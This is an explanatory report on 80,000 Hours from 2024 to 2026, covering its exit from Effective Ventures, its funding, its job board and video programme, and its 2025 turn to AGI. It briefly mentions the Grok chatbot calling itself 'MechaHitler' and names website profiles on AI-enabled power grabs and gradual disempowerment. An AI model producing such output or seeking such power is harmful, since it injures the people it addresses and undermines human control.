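# 80,000 Hours in 2024 and its turn to a strategy centred on AGI

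## What 80,000 Hours was in 2024, and how it left Effective Ventures

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that helps people choose careers in which they can do a lot of good. It is named after the rough number of hours in a working life. It is one of the best-known organisations in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to help others and act on them. For most of its history it was a project inside Effective Ventures (EV), a pair of charities, one in the UK and one in the US, and had no legal entity of its own. In 2024 it had a new chief executive and was leaving EV. In March 2025 it announced that it would put its proactive effort into helping the world handle the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.

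A few other terms come up often in the argument over that decision. In EA, a cause area is a broad problem to work on, such as global health, animal welfare or risks from AI. An organisation is cause-impartial if it commits to no cause area in advance and will back whichever seems to do the most good. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Definitions of AGI differ, and forecasts differ with them, so some writers prefer the term transformative AI, which means AI that would have very large effects on society, whether or not it meets anyone's definition of AGI. Timelines are estimates of how soon AGI or transformative AI will arrive. Much of the argument takes place on the EA Forum, the movement's main public discussion site, where readers vote on posts and comments.

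In 2024 the organisation ran five free services, aimed mainly at students and recent graduates. The website carried a career guide, profiles of world problems and reviews of career paths, and drew 6.6 million visits that year. The podcast released 45 long interviews with experts. The job board was a curated list of openings that offered either direct impact or useful experience. The advising team received 9,444 applications and held 1,317 one-to-one calls about people's careers. The fifth service was sourcing, in which staff drew up lists of promising candidates for hiring managers; they ran 129 searches in 2024. According to the review that 80,000 Hours published in September 2025, it paused sourcing in January 2021, when early data suggested that advising was more cost-effective, and restarted it in 2023. One reason for restarting was that it now thought transformative AI was more likely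 to arrive soon, which favoured programmes that produce results quickly.

### Three handovers in twenty months

In May 2022, 80,000 Hours announced that Howie Lempel was taking over from Benjamin Todd, who had run it for ten years (80,000 Hours, 2022). Lempel ran it for about six months. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, and a jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. EV had taken money from FTX and its foundation, and two EV trustees also held positions at the foundation. Until then EV's boards had made its executive decisions. Now EV needed someone to run the UK charity full time, and Lempel became its interim chief executive. Brenton Mayer took over 80,000 Hours, also on an interim basis.

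This lasted for about a year. In October 2023, Lempel noted in *Announcing Rob Gledhill as the new CEO of EV UK* (2023) that he would not return to 80,000 Hours and was joining Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the grantmaker that supplied most of 80,000 Hours' money. *Announcing Niel Bowerman as the next CEO of 80,000 Hours* (Wiblin, 2024) describes the search that followed. A committee of five, including podcast host Rob Wiblin, considered three internal candidates and dozens of outsiders, using staff surveys, work tests and the candidates' own accounts of their biggest successes and mistakes. They chose Niel Bowerman, already one of the organisation's leaders, and EV's two boards approved the choice in January 2024. The committee expected Bowerman to shift the strategy "to keep up with events in the world", and the turn to AGI a year later was consistent with that.

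80,000 Hours says that its prolonged interim arrangements created uncertainty and made ambitious long-term planning harder. It doesn't quantify the effect, but its budgets give some indication. The December 2023 fundraising round covered only nine months, so that the next chief executive could shape what came after. 80,000 Hours' *Financial accounts* (2024) lists actual spending for 2023 as $9.06 million against a budget of $14.51 million, with marketing at half its budget and rent at a third. The organisation spent only 62% of its total budget and so was not expanding as planned, though the leadership gap presumably doesn't explain all of the shortfall.

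### Leaving Effective Ventures

EV was a fiscal sponsor, a charity that lends its legal status to projects that have none. It began in 2011 as an umbrella for 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, and by late 2022 it housed around a dozen projects. A project that stayed with EV could hire staff and take tax-deductible donations in both countries, and leave much of its finance and legal work to a central team.

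The disadvantages became obvious after FTX collapsed. Zachary Robinson, who became chief executive of EV's US charity in January 2023, acknowledges several problems in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024). In mid-2022 EV had one in-house lawyer, who had just started. Some projects had spent money that FTX's foundation had promised but not yet paid. Trustees gave more time than charity trustees usually do but still had too little for any single project. After the collapse, EV made staff across all its projects clear public comments on FTX centrally, because a lawsuit over one project's words would affect every other project. The two charities eventually paid the FTX estate $26.8 million, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

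80,000 Hours had considered leaving Effective Ventures (EV) at various points over three years. In May 2023 it investigated whether the time had come, and decided that it had. In November, EV UK's trustees concluded that all their projects should leave (Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024*, 2024), and the plan became public on 13 December (Robinson, *EV updates*, 2023). Five days later, *80,000 Hours spin out announcement and fundraising* (80,000 Hours and Bowerman, 2023) gave three reasons for going. The organisation wanted a governing structure that fitted its purpose, operations systems that fitted its staff, and an end to sharing financial, legal and reputational risks with other projects. The last reason seems the weightiest, given what EV had just been through.

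Some forum readers wondered who was behind the break-up, and one suggested that the Charity Commission might have pushed for it. The Commission regulates charities in England and Wales and had opened an inquiry into EV UK after the collapse. Rob Gledhill, who was taking over as EV UK's chief executive, denied the suggestion, and the Commission's report of May 2024 found that the trustees had met their legal duties. Robinson later wrote that most of the projects had wanted to leave. For 80,000 Hours, this is consistent with the dates, since its own investigation came six months before the trustees' decision.

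80,000 Hours incorporated a new charity on 13 June 2024, according to the Charity Commission's *Governing document 80,000 HOURS FOUNDATION*. From the third quarter of the year, it added seven people to its operations team to take on work that EV had done. The Commission registered the charity on 7 March 2025, and the spin-out took effect on 1 April, a little over fifteen months after the announcement. EV had estimated that spinning out all its projects would take one to two years. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, left sooner, in February 2024, and Giving What We Can left that August.

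After leaving Effective Ventures, 80,000 Hours was still setting up its own HR, finance and governance systems in mid-2025. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025) records a balance of £994,653 in the 80,000 Hours fund three months after the exit. EV UK has stopped taking on projects and expects to wind down in 2026 or later.

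### How independent it became

Two British organisations came out of the split. 80,000 Hours Limited, a nonprofit company, runs the programmes and employs the operations team. 80,000 Hours Foundation, the registered charity, handles donations and owns the intellectual property. The Foundation's registered purposes, which do not refer to AI, are careers advice for people up to 25, public education about work in the charity sector, and research into poverty.

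80,000 Hours named the members of both boards when it announced the completed spin-out in May 2025. All three trustees of the Foundation, which owns the name and receives the donations, came from EV or a project EV had housed. Susan Shi was EV's general counsel and was about to move to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), another EV project, which runs EA conferences and the EA Forum. Anna Weldon was CEA's chief operating officer and a former EV board member. Katie Hearsum, the chair, was chief operating officer at Longview, and 80,000 Hours features her on its site as someone whose career it changed.

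Limited's board is drawn from a somewhat wider circle. Weldon sits on it too, with Alex Lawsen of Open Philanthropy, who used to manage the advising team. The other three are Konstantin Sietzy of the UK government's AI Security Institute, Joshua Rosenberg of the Forecasting Research Institute, and Emma Abele, a former head of METR, which tests what AI systems can do. They understand the work, but they are not representative of the people who might question it. Robinson had met the same problem at EV, where trustees who knew the EA world were useful but tended to have conflicts of interest, and few people were both eligible and willing to serve. Still, the share of seats held by staff of Open Philanthropy, the funder, fell from one in three at EV UK to one in five at Limited and none at the Foundation.

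80,000 Hours was least independent in its funding. The December 2023 post asked the public for $1.2 million, the last 20% of nine months' general budget, because Open Philanthropy had already covered the other 80%. The 80% figure understates the dependence, because the general budget excluded marketing, which Open Philanthropy was also paying for. The grants that Open Philanthropy lists for 2023 total $15.9 million, or about 90% of 80,000 Hours' $17.8 million income that year if all the grants fell in the same accounting year. In October 2024 Open Philanthropy (2024) recommended another $6.6 million for general support, equal to 64% of what 80,000 Hours spent in 2024, though the grant may well have been meant for 2025.

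A commenter under the fundraising post, barkbellowroar, asked why anyone besides Open Philanthropy should give. The commenter argued that if Open Philanthropy was going to support 80,000 Hours because it served Open Philanthropy's aims, small donors might do better to fund a careers service for EA's other causes. The commenter added that both organisations had moved towards longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a leading moral priority. Bowerman replied that 80,000 Hours had been interested in longtermism for several years before its first Open Philanthropy grant, and that people who did not find its focus areas pressing could reasonably give elsewhere. He pointed to Probably Good, a careers service that covers more causes. Another commenter, omernevo, who had helped set up Probably Good, wrote that Bowerman and his colleagues had been a great help.

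That is a decent answer to the charge that the funder bought the priorities, but it does less to address the risk of relying on one large donor. 80,000 Hours aimed to hold enough in reserve to operate for twelve months, which would soften a sudden withdrawal but hardly replace a donor of this size. It closed the funding round in March 2024 without giving a total in its notice. Leaving EV freed 80,000 Hours from other projects' lawsuits and rules, but it still depended on Open Philanthropy, which also provided most of EV UK's funding.

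### Staff, money and attention

The organisation grew throughout this upheaval. The first three rows below are 80,000 Hours' own figures, and the rest follow by division.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and contractors (full-time equivalent) | 24.1 | 33.96 | 36.81 |
| Cost | $6.66M | $9.09M | $10.38M |
| Engagement hours | 445,955 | 531,374 | 578,733 |
| Cost per head | $276,000 | $268,000 | $282,000 |
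| Engagement hours per head | 18,500 | 15,600 | 15,700 |
| Cost per engagement hour | $14.93 | $17.11 | $17.94 |

Over the two years, staff grew by 53% and costs by 56%, while engagement hours (80,000 Hours' estimate of the time people spend with its content) grew by 30%. Engagement hours per staff member fell by 15%, all of it in 2023. In 2024, staff and engagement hours grew at about the same pace. The podcast accounts for roughly three quarters of the added hours.

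The last row overstates the cost of an hour of attention because the costs include more than the engagement hours do. The hours cover the website, podcast, videos, books and audio articles, but leave out the job board, advising and most of the time that comes from paid marketing. The costs include all of these, with about $3 million for marketing in 2024 alone. Engagement hours also don't measure whether anyone changed jobs. For that, 80,000 Hours has counted "plan changes", cases where someone made a major career decision that they say they might not have made otherwise. It had tracked 604 by the end of 2022 and guessed that the true number was near 2,000. It also estimates that people change course one to four years after using the service, so the effects of its 2023 hiring could not have shown up in plan changes by the end of that year.

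The day after the fundraising post went up, a reader, GMcGowan, raised what they called "the obvious awkward question". They pointed out that staff numbers had risen by about 35% that year, yet clicks on job vacancies were the only key metric that had clearly moved. They asked whether the impact was delayed, missing from the metrics, or not growing with the staff. The question reached a karma score of 82, against 43 for the reply. Karma is the forum's net total of votes for and against, with some users' votes counting more than others'.

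Bowerman answered service by service. He said time spent on the website mostly followed marketing spending, which had not risen much in 2023. He found the podcast's ups and downs "more mysterious". The advising team had lost a manager and had focused on headhunting and call quality. The job board was still growing, with less staff time than before. Some of the new hires worked on internal systems, which would not directly affect these numbers, and he also expected some diminishing returns from a larger staff.

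GMcGowan's point still holds on the full-year figures, but less strongly. In 2023 advising calls rose by 6%, podcast listening by 11%, web engagement by 28% and job board clicks by 81%, while headcount, including contractors, rose by 41%. Only job board clicks grew faster than headcount, and the job board was using less staff time. The web figure should be treated with some caution because a change to the site's cookie banner in 2023 affected the counts.

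barkbellowroar pressed the same point, quoting 80,000 Hours' own earlier guess that its impact per staff member was falling. Bowerman replied, correctly, that diminishing returns are compatible with a growing total, and added that further growth was still well above the cost-effectiveness bar for similar organisations. The crux is what the last few hires achieved, which no average can settle. When John Salter asked for evidence, Bowerman said that much of the data contained personal details or came from analyses 80,000 Hours could not share, and that work on the annual review in spring 2024 might yield more.

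80,000 Hours published no external review in 2024. After its review of 2021 and 2022, the next came out in September 2025 and covers 2023 to mid-2025. The organisation was not fundraising at the time and had considered publishing nothing, but settled on a "minimal version" that looks backwards and leaves out opinionated reflections and future plans. 80,000 Hours warns that the brevity makes the picture more positive, partly because challenges are harder to write about clearly. It also revised some older figures after changes in tracking and stopped tracking some metrics.

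One unwelcome finding in the review came from an internal analysis in the second quarter of 2025, which suggested that advertising was not attracting the most promising users as cheaply as 80,000 Hours wanted. The organisation had spent $4.8 million on social media ads and YouTube sponsorships since the start of 2023, and it cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million. The review also cites the 2024 EA Survey, in which 59% of respondents named 80,000 Hours as important for getting involved in EA. This is good evidence of its influence within the movement, but the survey reaches only people who joined and stayed. The review gives no new total to compare with the 604 plan changes, and no estimate of what each one cost.

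## Growing the job board and starting a video programme

The job board was the only service that grew faster than the staff in 2023, and it kept growing in 2024. Conor Barnes, who runs it, selects from vacancies that other organisations have advertised. 80,000 Hours lists roles that could help directly with one of the problems it considers most pressing, or that could build career capital, meaning the skills, connections and credentials for working on those problems later. It lists many junior roles mainly for their career capital.

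Staff find jobs for the board by regularly checking the vacancy pages of a list of organisations and taking suggestions from experts, colleagues and the public. When they already know the organisation and the type of role, they normally spend less than a minute on a vacancy. They look longer at unfamiliar ones and sometimes ask outside experts. 80,000 Hours asks readers to treat a listing as a positive signal and the absence of one as neutral, because the board misses many jobs, such as those at new organisations or at employers with too many vacancies to read through.

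| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacancies published | 4,317 | 5,210 | 5,498 |
| Clicks on vacancies | 431,602 | 781,381 | 961,519 |
| Clicks per vacancy | 100 | 150 | 175 |

Over the two years, vacancies rose by 27% while clicks more than doubled, so most of the growth in clicks came from more clicks per listing. 80,000 Hours reports that it more than halved the main staff time needed to run the board while clicks doubled, partly by automating the work and partly by improving the site for users. The click figures support the reported doubling, but 80,000 Hours gives no figures for staff hours. If staff time did fall by more than half, each hour produced more than four times as many clicks as before.

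80,000 Hours knows of 142 people who found an opportunity on the board and landed it in 2024, or about one for every 6,800 clicks. It thinks the true number may be up to three times as high, since people report late or not at all. At most, that would be 426 placements, or one for every 2,300 clicks. The count also includes volunteer projects and grants, and some of these people would presumably have found the same opening elsewhere, since every vacancy was public. The sourcing team uses a stricter test, counting only placements where the search made some difference to the outcome. It has counted 24 from 491 searches since 2023.

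### Whether to list jobs at OpenAI

Click counts don't distinguish harmful jobs from good ones. Raemon (2024) argued in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, a July EA Forum post, that 80,000 Hours was sending people to a company that no longer deserved the help. OpenAI had promised 20% of the computing power it had at the time to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people. According to Raemon, the team received far less than that, and OpenAI disbanded it when its leader left. OpenAI had also used agreements that stopped former staff from criticising the company or revealing that the agreements existed. Helen Toner, a former board member, had said that its chief executive, Sam Altman, misled the board.

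Raemon accepted that some people might still do good at OpenAI, but argued that they would need unusual skill and knowledge of the company, and that a job board doesn't select for either. The post reached a karma score of 266.

Barnes replied within two hours, agreeing that OpenAI had been manipulative and could not be relied on to put existential safety first. But Barnes said that listing a job did not mean endorsing the employer, and that 80,000 Hours had already cut its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. Barnes argued that even a reckless company would want to stop competitors from stealing its models, and that the world is better off if those models don't leak. Safety work could also be valuable, even when it came second to making the models more capable.

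That was already a retreat from February 2024, when Benjamin Hilton, then at 80,000 Hours, wrote that working at an AI lab could be the best career step for some readers, even in a non-safety role. He gave this as the core reason for listing such jobs.

Raemon called the case for security roles reasonable and focused on the safety roles, asking how 80,000 Hours would know if OpenAI attached the word "alignment" to ordinary product work. Raemon put a 60% chance on one current research vacancy being work of that kind. Barnes answered that the board already left out some safety-sounding OpenAI roles, and that it made more sense to judge whole teams. It would count against listing a team if the team published no relevant safety research within about a year or changed its stated goal to one less focused on safety. Barnes said the difference between them was that Barnes did not expect the team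 descriptions to be "straightforward lies".

Raemon thought OpenAI's broken promise on computing power had already shown that its written statements were worth little. In Raemon's view, 80,000 Hours needed to judge each job for itself, because OpenAI could also be vague, deceive itself, or be honestly wrong about which research helps.

Raemon's argument seems stronger. Barnes was not relying on OpenAI's word alone, since publications are outside evidence. But a year is a long time for someone who has already taken the job, and a team can publish good work on making today's products behave well that helps little with more dangerous systems. Judging whether a team's work would help with those systems takes far more than a minute per vacancy, although 80,000 Hours could do it once for each team and reuse the answer.

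Another commenter, Elizabeth, questioned what the listing itself added, since OpenAI was the most publicised AI company in the world and anyone who learned of its jobs only from 80,000 Hours was unlikely to contribute much to safety there. On this view, the listing was more likely to reassure people who were hesitating. The objection is strong for safety researchers, but weaker for, say, a security engineer who has heard of OpenAI and never thought of protecting AI models as a career.

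Much of the remaining disagreement was about whether readers would notice the distinction between a role and its employer. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought that many would take a listing as an endorsement whatever the disclaimer said, given what 80,000 Hours is known for. He suggested a separate section for organisations that 80,000 Hours was happy to endorse, but said he would have reason to reconsider if a survey found that fewer than 10% of users had this impression. Habryka worried more about politeness, arguing that 80,000 Hours was acting as a kind of rating agency, which has to be able to publish bad ratings, and that it should compare working at OpenAI to joining a tobacco company in the hope of reducing the harm. Barnes changed the disclaimer on 5 July. Raemon called the new wording an improvement but still pretty insufficient, and later that month another reader, Linda Linsefors, could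 not find it.

As of June 2026, 80,000 Hours still states in its job board guidance that "we endorse the role, not the organisation". The guidance allows for roles at organisations that do harm overall, if the role doesn't directly cause a lot of harm and offers a chance to do good, improve the organisation or gain skills. 80,000 Hours adds that such a role should be significantly better than the person's other options, because working there might change their values or signal support for harmful work. The guidance doesn't include Barnes's two signs.

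In August 2024, 80,000 Hours also rewrote its main advice on the subject, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). 80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024) wrote on the forum that events since the original had made them more concerned about these jobs. The new verdict is "it's complicated", and 80,000 Hours recommends considering safety research, some governance work, information security, and jobs designing a company's rules for releasing its systems. It thinks the overwhelming majority of other roles probably speed up progress towards dangerous AI, and that avoiding them is a reasonable rule of thumb, with exceptions. 80,000 Hours still accepts a weaker form of Hilton's argument, as it rates the career capital from these companies among the best available for people going into AI safety.

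### From two explainers to a video programme

80,000 Hours' first serious attempt at video was a pair of ten-minute explainers on risks from advanced AI and from catastrophic pandemics. Phoebe Brooks, a writer and director, adapted them from articles on the website. 80,000 Hours then paid to show them to new audiences. According to its advertisement for a Head of Video, *Open position* (2024), an hour of viewing cost $0.40, and people watched nearly 60% of a video on average.

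The $0.40 an hour covers only advertising. When 80,000 Hours released the explainers, it estimated that an extra hour of attention cost about a hundredth as much for a video as for an article, but about a tenth as much once production was included. That implies a full cost of roughly $4 an hour.

Some readers distrusted the numbers. One pointed out that the AI video had 1.1 million views but only about 500 likes and 50 comments, which would look suspicious to a viewer. 80,000 Hours replied that far fewer people would have seen the videos without advertising, and that a quarter of viewers had watched the AI video to the end. It added that unpaid growth was hard to predict and favoured popular topics, and that it didn't want to restrict itself to those. The completion figures are decent evidence that people watched, but not that anyone cared, which is closer to what the reader was asking about.

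In mid-2024, 80,000 Hours decided to start a dedicated programme, citing the success of the explainers and a general shift from reading to watching. The advertisement, which closed on 25 August, made a comparison with the podcast, which began in 2017 and by then reached more than 100,000 listeners. The new head would choose what to make, but 80,000 Hours sketched four possibilities:

- Fifteen-minute vlogs in which one host thinks through their own career. A consistent personality could build a loyal following without advertising.
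- Thirty videos a month of under a minute each, for TikTok and similar platforms. Most would get few views, but a handful might reach tens of millions.
- Adaptations of the website's best research articles. This was closest to what 80,000 Hours had already done and reused work it had already paid for, but the videos would depend on paid promotion.
- Ninety-minute video essays on subjects such as a nuclear close call. The audience would be small, but the format left room for depth and could earn respect for its research.

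Separately, the podcast team moved to a "video-first" strategy in late 2024. 80,000 Hours credits video with the 22% rise in podcast engagement that year, because listening on audio platforms stayed mostly flat. This roughly fits the figures, since YouTube supplied 20% of the podcast's hours in 2024, or about 75,000, and the total rose by about 69,000. But the team also released 45 interviews, up from 31 the year before, so some of the increase may have come from the extra interviews.

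Growth was faster in 2025. The podcast beat its monthly record by 43% in March and the new record by 59% in June, by which time YouTube accounted for 64% of engagement. 80,000 Hours thinks this growth may be less exciting than the same growth elsewhere, because YouTube viewers may be less engaged.

### AI in Context

Chana Messinger started as head of video in February 2025, and Aric Floyd, a former actor, joined as host. In July they launched a YouTube channel, AI in Context. Messinger and Floyd said in *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* that it would cover the risks of transformative AI and what people can do about them. The channel doesn't quite match any of the sketched formats. It has a single host, as the vlogs would have had, but it makes long documentary films with professional crews and sets.

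The first film, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, runs for 34 minutes and dramatises AI 2027, a scenario in which AI quickly overtakes people. The team expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views. It got nearly two million in a week. The second film was about an episode in which Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". Messinger (2025), in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*, gives the results as of that December:

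| | AI 2027 film | "MechaHitler" film |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9M | 2.7M |
| Hours watched | 1.4M | 419,000 |
| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
| Cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

People watched the first film for more than twice as many hours as 80,000 Hours recorded for all its content in 2024. Its cost per hour is also more impressive than the explainers' $0.40 because it includes production. The reader's complaint about the explainers mostly doesn't apply to the AI 2027 film, which had about 363,000 likes, or 4% of views, compared with roughly 0.05% for the explainer on AI. Messinger credits the topic, the story, Floyd's presenting, the cinematic look, constant testing of titles and thumbnails, and a mention in a newsletter sent to 500,000 people.

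Some viewers called the film speculative or alarmist, and Matt Reardon criticised it for not really making an argument. That criticism matters more for an organisation that wants people to change careers than for an entertainment channel.

The programme kept growing in 2026. In *New Video*, Messinger and Floyd (2026) announced a third film in March, on the message of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because they felt they had been "circling around" their central message. By then the first film had passed ten million views. The second won a public-vote prize for documentary storytelling at the Webby Awards, which honour work on the internet. *Open position* (2026), an 80,000 Hours job advertisement that closed in June, described a team of four full-time staff plus contractors, and three films with more than a million views each. The organisation wanted someone to develop a second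 channel and help reach audiences on Chinese platforms.

### What cheap attention is worth

80,000 Hours cut its paid marketing after a 2025 analysis found that the ads didn't attract promising users cheaply enough. The $4.8 million it had spent reached hundreds of millions of people at a low price, and newsletter subscribers doubled from 279,037 at the end of 2022 to 562,535 two years later. Results met or exceeded expectations on average. The review gives neither the analysis's method nor a cost per promising user, so outsiders can't tell how large the shortfall was. 80,000 Hours kept its book giveaway, which the finding did not affect, and moved its marketing effort towards unpaid content, starting with video.

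Video could fail in the same way. YouTube recommends films to people who will watch them, who may not be able to change careers to work on AI risk. Messinger estimates that an hour of watching is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the website. Viewers are a less selected group than readers and probably less engaged, though more of them would never have found 80,000 Hours otherwise. By that estimate, the first film cost between $0.33 and $33 per equivalent hour of reading, and the second between about $1.20 and $117.

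Messinger argues that even the pessimistic end compares well with other programmes that 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile. This looks plausible for the first film but less so for the second, because the organisation's average cost per engagement hour in 2024 was about $18, and even that was an overestimate. The range is too wide for the cost per hour to show whether the films are a good use of money.

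Better evidence would show who watches and what they do afterwards, but Messinger wrote that the team had no good data on either. The team wanted viewers to act on what they had learned but was not sure how. A commenter, Stien, who works on evidence about animal charities, asked what the team was evaluating the films for. Messinger replied in January 2026 that it had no end metric yet and that this was its biggest open question.

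The team's fourth film, announced in *New video from AI in Context*, is about the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023. Its request to viewers is more definite. A companion page, 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, sorts viewers by the influence they might have and promotes the organisation's advising service. 80,000 Hours first addresses people who work at frontier AI companies or expect to soon, and tells them that they have rare influence which may soon disappear. Its examples include OpenAI employees who raised concerns about the company's political activities and won clarifications and commitments.

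## Deciding to focus on AGI: the reasons, the plan and what changed

80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016. In March 2025 it decided how much of its own effort to devote to them. Until then, the amount had varied from year to year and between programmes.

### The lead-up

In late 2023 some donors wanted to know whether 80,000 Hours was a good choice for someone who cared mainly about AI safety. 80,000 Hours and Bowerman answered in that December's fundraising post with a list of the year's work on AI up to 9 November. The job board had sent about 190,000 clicks to AI safety and policy roles, roughly a quarter of its clicks that year. The sourcing team had run 48 searches for AI-focused roles, about half its total for the year. The list also included 14 podcast episodes, ten newsletters and four new career reviews. Even so, 80,000 Hours described its focus as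 problems that threaten the long-term future, listing pandemics and nuclear war alongside AI. Bowerman told a commenter that he saw no strong reason to change focus, "at least for the time being".

Public statements from 2024 give little sign of a coming turn. On becoming chief executive in January, Bowerman wrote of "the world's most pressing problems" in a message that Wiblin published, and did not mention AI. Arden Koehler, who led the website, wrote in August about whether to take jobs at AI companies, which is a different question from whether 80,000 Hours should focus on AGI. In October, *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) raised factory farming to the organisation's top tier, roughly level with smaller existential risks such as nuclear weapons but still below AI. 80,000 Hours was also writing or considering new articles on global health,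 wild animal suffering and invertebrate welfare. Five months later it announced that it would stop writing about such subjects, so it presumably had not yet settled on AGI in October.

By December, posts on the EA Forum had become more urgent. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, Todd (2024) wrote that the field had grown rapidly since ChatGPT and that funding hadn't kept up. A day later, in *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, Nikola (2024) gave a median date of 2027 for AGI. Neither post was about 80,000 Hours' strategy.

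The evidence for an earlier start is retrospective. Messinger commented on 80,000 Hours' announcement that the organisation had been talking about the change "for more than a year", which would put the first discussions around the time of Bowerman's appointment or before. But Messinger had joined only a month earlier and had no part in the decision. In its September 2025 review, 80,000 Hours linked the 2023 restart of sourcing to shorter AI timelines, and said the stability since Bowerman's appointment had given it room to develop a strategic focus. The leadership most likely debated the change during 2024 while the programmes continued with broader plans.

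### The argument

80,000 Hours and Bowerman (2025) announced the decision on the forum on 20 March, in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. They argued that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030, and that people have a limited time to influence it before laws and norms settle. They also argued that 80,000 Hours could help more people do this, and that a cause-impartial organisation should therefore concentrate its effort on AGI.

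They called AGI by 2030 "far from guaranteed", but much more plausible than most staff would have thought five years earlier. They cited the combined forecast on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, and the research group Epoch's work on what might limit the growth of AI systems. They also cited insiders at AI companies, who know the technology well but have an interest in talking it up. The last source, from the research group Convergence Analysis, discussed the arguments for and against short timelines. Its writer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, was about to join 80,000 Hours.

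A commenter named David strongly objected to the Metaculus forecast. Its question requires an AI system to pass tests of coding and general knowledge, assemble a complicated model car and imitate a human. None of these tasks takes days or weeks of sustained work or tests whether the system can learn a new task as fast as a person. David accepted that a system able to do all this might be AGI, or a year or two away from it, but called that "a highly substantive assumption".

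Bowerman agreed that the Metaculus question was "a mediocre proxy for AGI", for the reasons David gave. He had included it mainly to show how far timelines had moved. He also posted two footnotes he had cut from the announcement. Internally, 80,000 Hours mostly used a definition from Google DeepMind, under which a "competent AGI" performs at least as well as half of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. He noted that the Metaculus question leaves out long-term planning but requires robotics, which DeepMind's definition does not. He also thought AI might become strategically important before it met DeepMind's definition, for example by automating AI research.

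Bowerman's defence holds for the change in the forecast but not for the date itself, which the announcement had offered as support for AGI arriving within several years. According to Cody Fenwick of 80,000 Hours, the date on a single Metaculus question moved from about 2057 in March 2022 to 2030 three years later. When the thread turned to better forecasts, Bowerman suggested a recent report by Qureshi, apparently the one in the announcement, and said he hadn't read it.

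The announcement left the full case for later, and Todd (2025) published it on 5 April as *The case for AGI by 2030*. Todd identified four drivers of progress, which 80,000 Hours summarised for podcast listeners as larger base models, training models to reason, giving them longer to think, and building software around them for tasks with many steps. Todd argued that if these trends continued, AI might surpass people in various fields by 2028 and speed up research, although ill-defined work and long projects remained difficult. Todd also expected growth in computing power and the number of AI researchers to run into limits around 2030, so either transformative AI would arrive by about then or progress would slow considerably.

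80,000 Hours has since moved its own estimate later. Early in 2026 it edited its website's copy of the announcement, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), to replace "AGI by 2030" with "AGI within the next decade". It now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, but gives neither period a probability above 50%. This conflicts slightly with Todd's argument, which treated the years before 2030 as more likely. In February 2026, Nikola similarly moved the median to the end of 2029 because AI had affected the world less in 2025 than expected.

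Other views differ more widely. In the AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, AI takes over AI research and surpasses people at almost everything by the end of 2027. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's effects will spread slowly even if its capabilities improve fast, because people and organisations take time to change how they work. If they are right, there could be more time to shape institutions than 80,000 Hours assumed, even if AGI arrives early.

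80,000 Hours gave less support for the rest of its argument, and asserted the window of opportunity in a single sentence. In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) adds that laws, norms and institutions around AI are still forming, and that only a few thousand people work on the problem. Both points are reasonable, but influencing careers is a slow way to use a short window. 80,000 Hours estimates a lag of one to four years, so someone who found the website in 2025 might not start a new job until 2029. This favours services that fill jobs quickly. It also favours older users who can contribute sooner, whom Koehler hoped to attract with a more urgent message.

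80,000 Hours had ranked AI first for nine years without concentrating on it, so the ranking alone doesn't explain the change. The further reason was that it didn't have enough writers and researchers to cover AI safety well, and thought that their next hour would do more good there than anywhere else. A critic later complained that 80,000 Hours was in effect declaring that the analysis of how to do good was finished. Koehler replied that organisations always need some intermediate goal to aim at. That is true, although a narrower goal does more harm if the ranking is wrong. 80,000 Hours called the decision a bet, and accepted that people might reject it because they expected AGI later, thought it less dangerous, or saw more value in covering many causes.

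### The plan for 2025

80,000 Hours set itself four goals for the year:

- Understand the biggest risks from advanced AI, and how to reduce them, in more depth.
- Explain to people why and how they can help.
- Connect users with useful jobs, through more sourcing, more outreach and more attention to the best roles on the job board.
- Build an internal culture that moves faster and automates more.

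To choose between projects, staff would ask "How much does this work help make AI go better?" rather than how closely the work was related to AI. This test still allows work on biosecurity where AI makes pandemics more likely, and general career advice if it prepares people for AI work. 80,000 Hours admitted that applying the test would take a lot of judgement calls, such as whether a podcast guest on another subject would bring in enough listeners. For articles, its rule of thumb was that readers could assume it would publish nothing new on topics unrelated to AGI for the foreseeable future.

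### What changed in each programme

The website changed most. Koehler felt that it didn't reflect the possibility of short timelines or the range of risks from AI. The web team added a section on AI and published profiles of AI-enabled power grabs, catastrophic misuse of AI and gradual disempowerment, in which people lose control of society little by little. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) placed the power-grab profile near the top of the ranking that June. Older articles stayed up but were promoted less, and new visitors would still start with the career guide, which teaches general principles. The list of problems still included factory farming, wild animal suffering, global health and climate change when Small Wars Journal (2026) reprinted it in January 2026.

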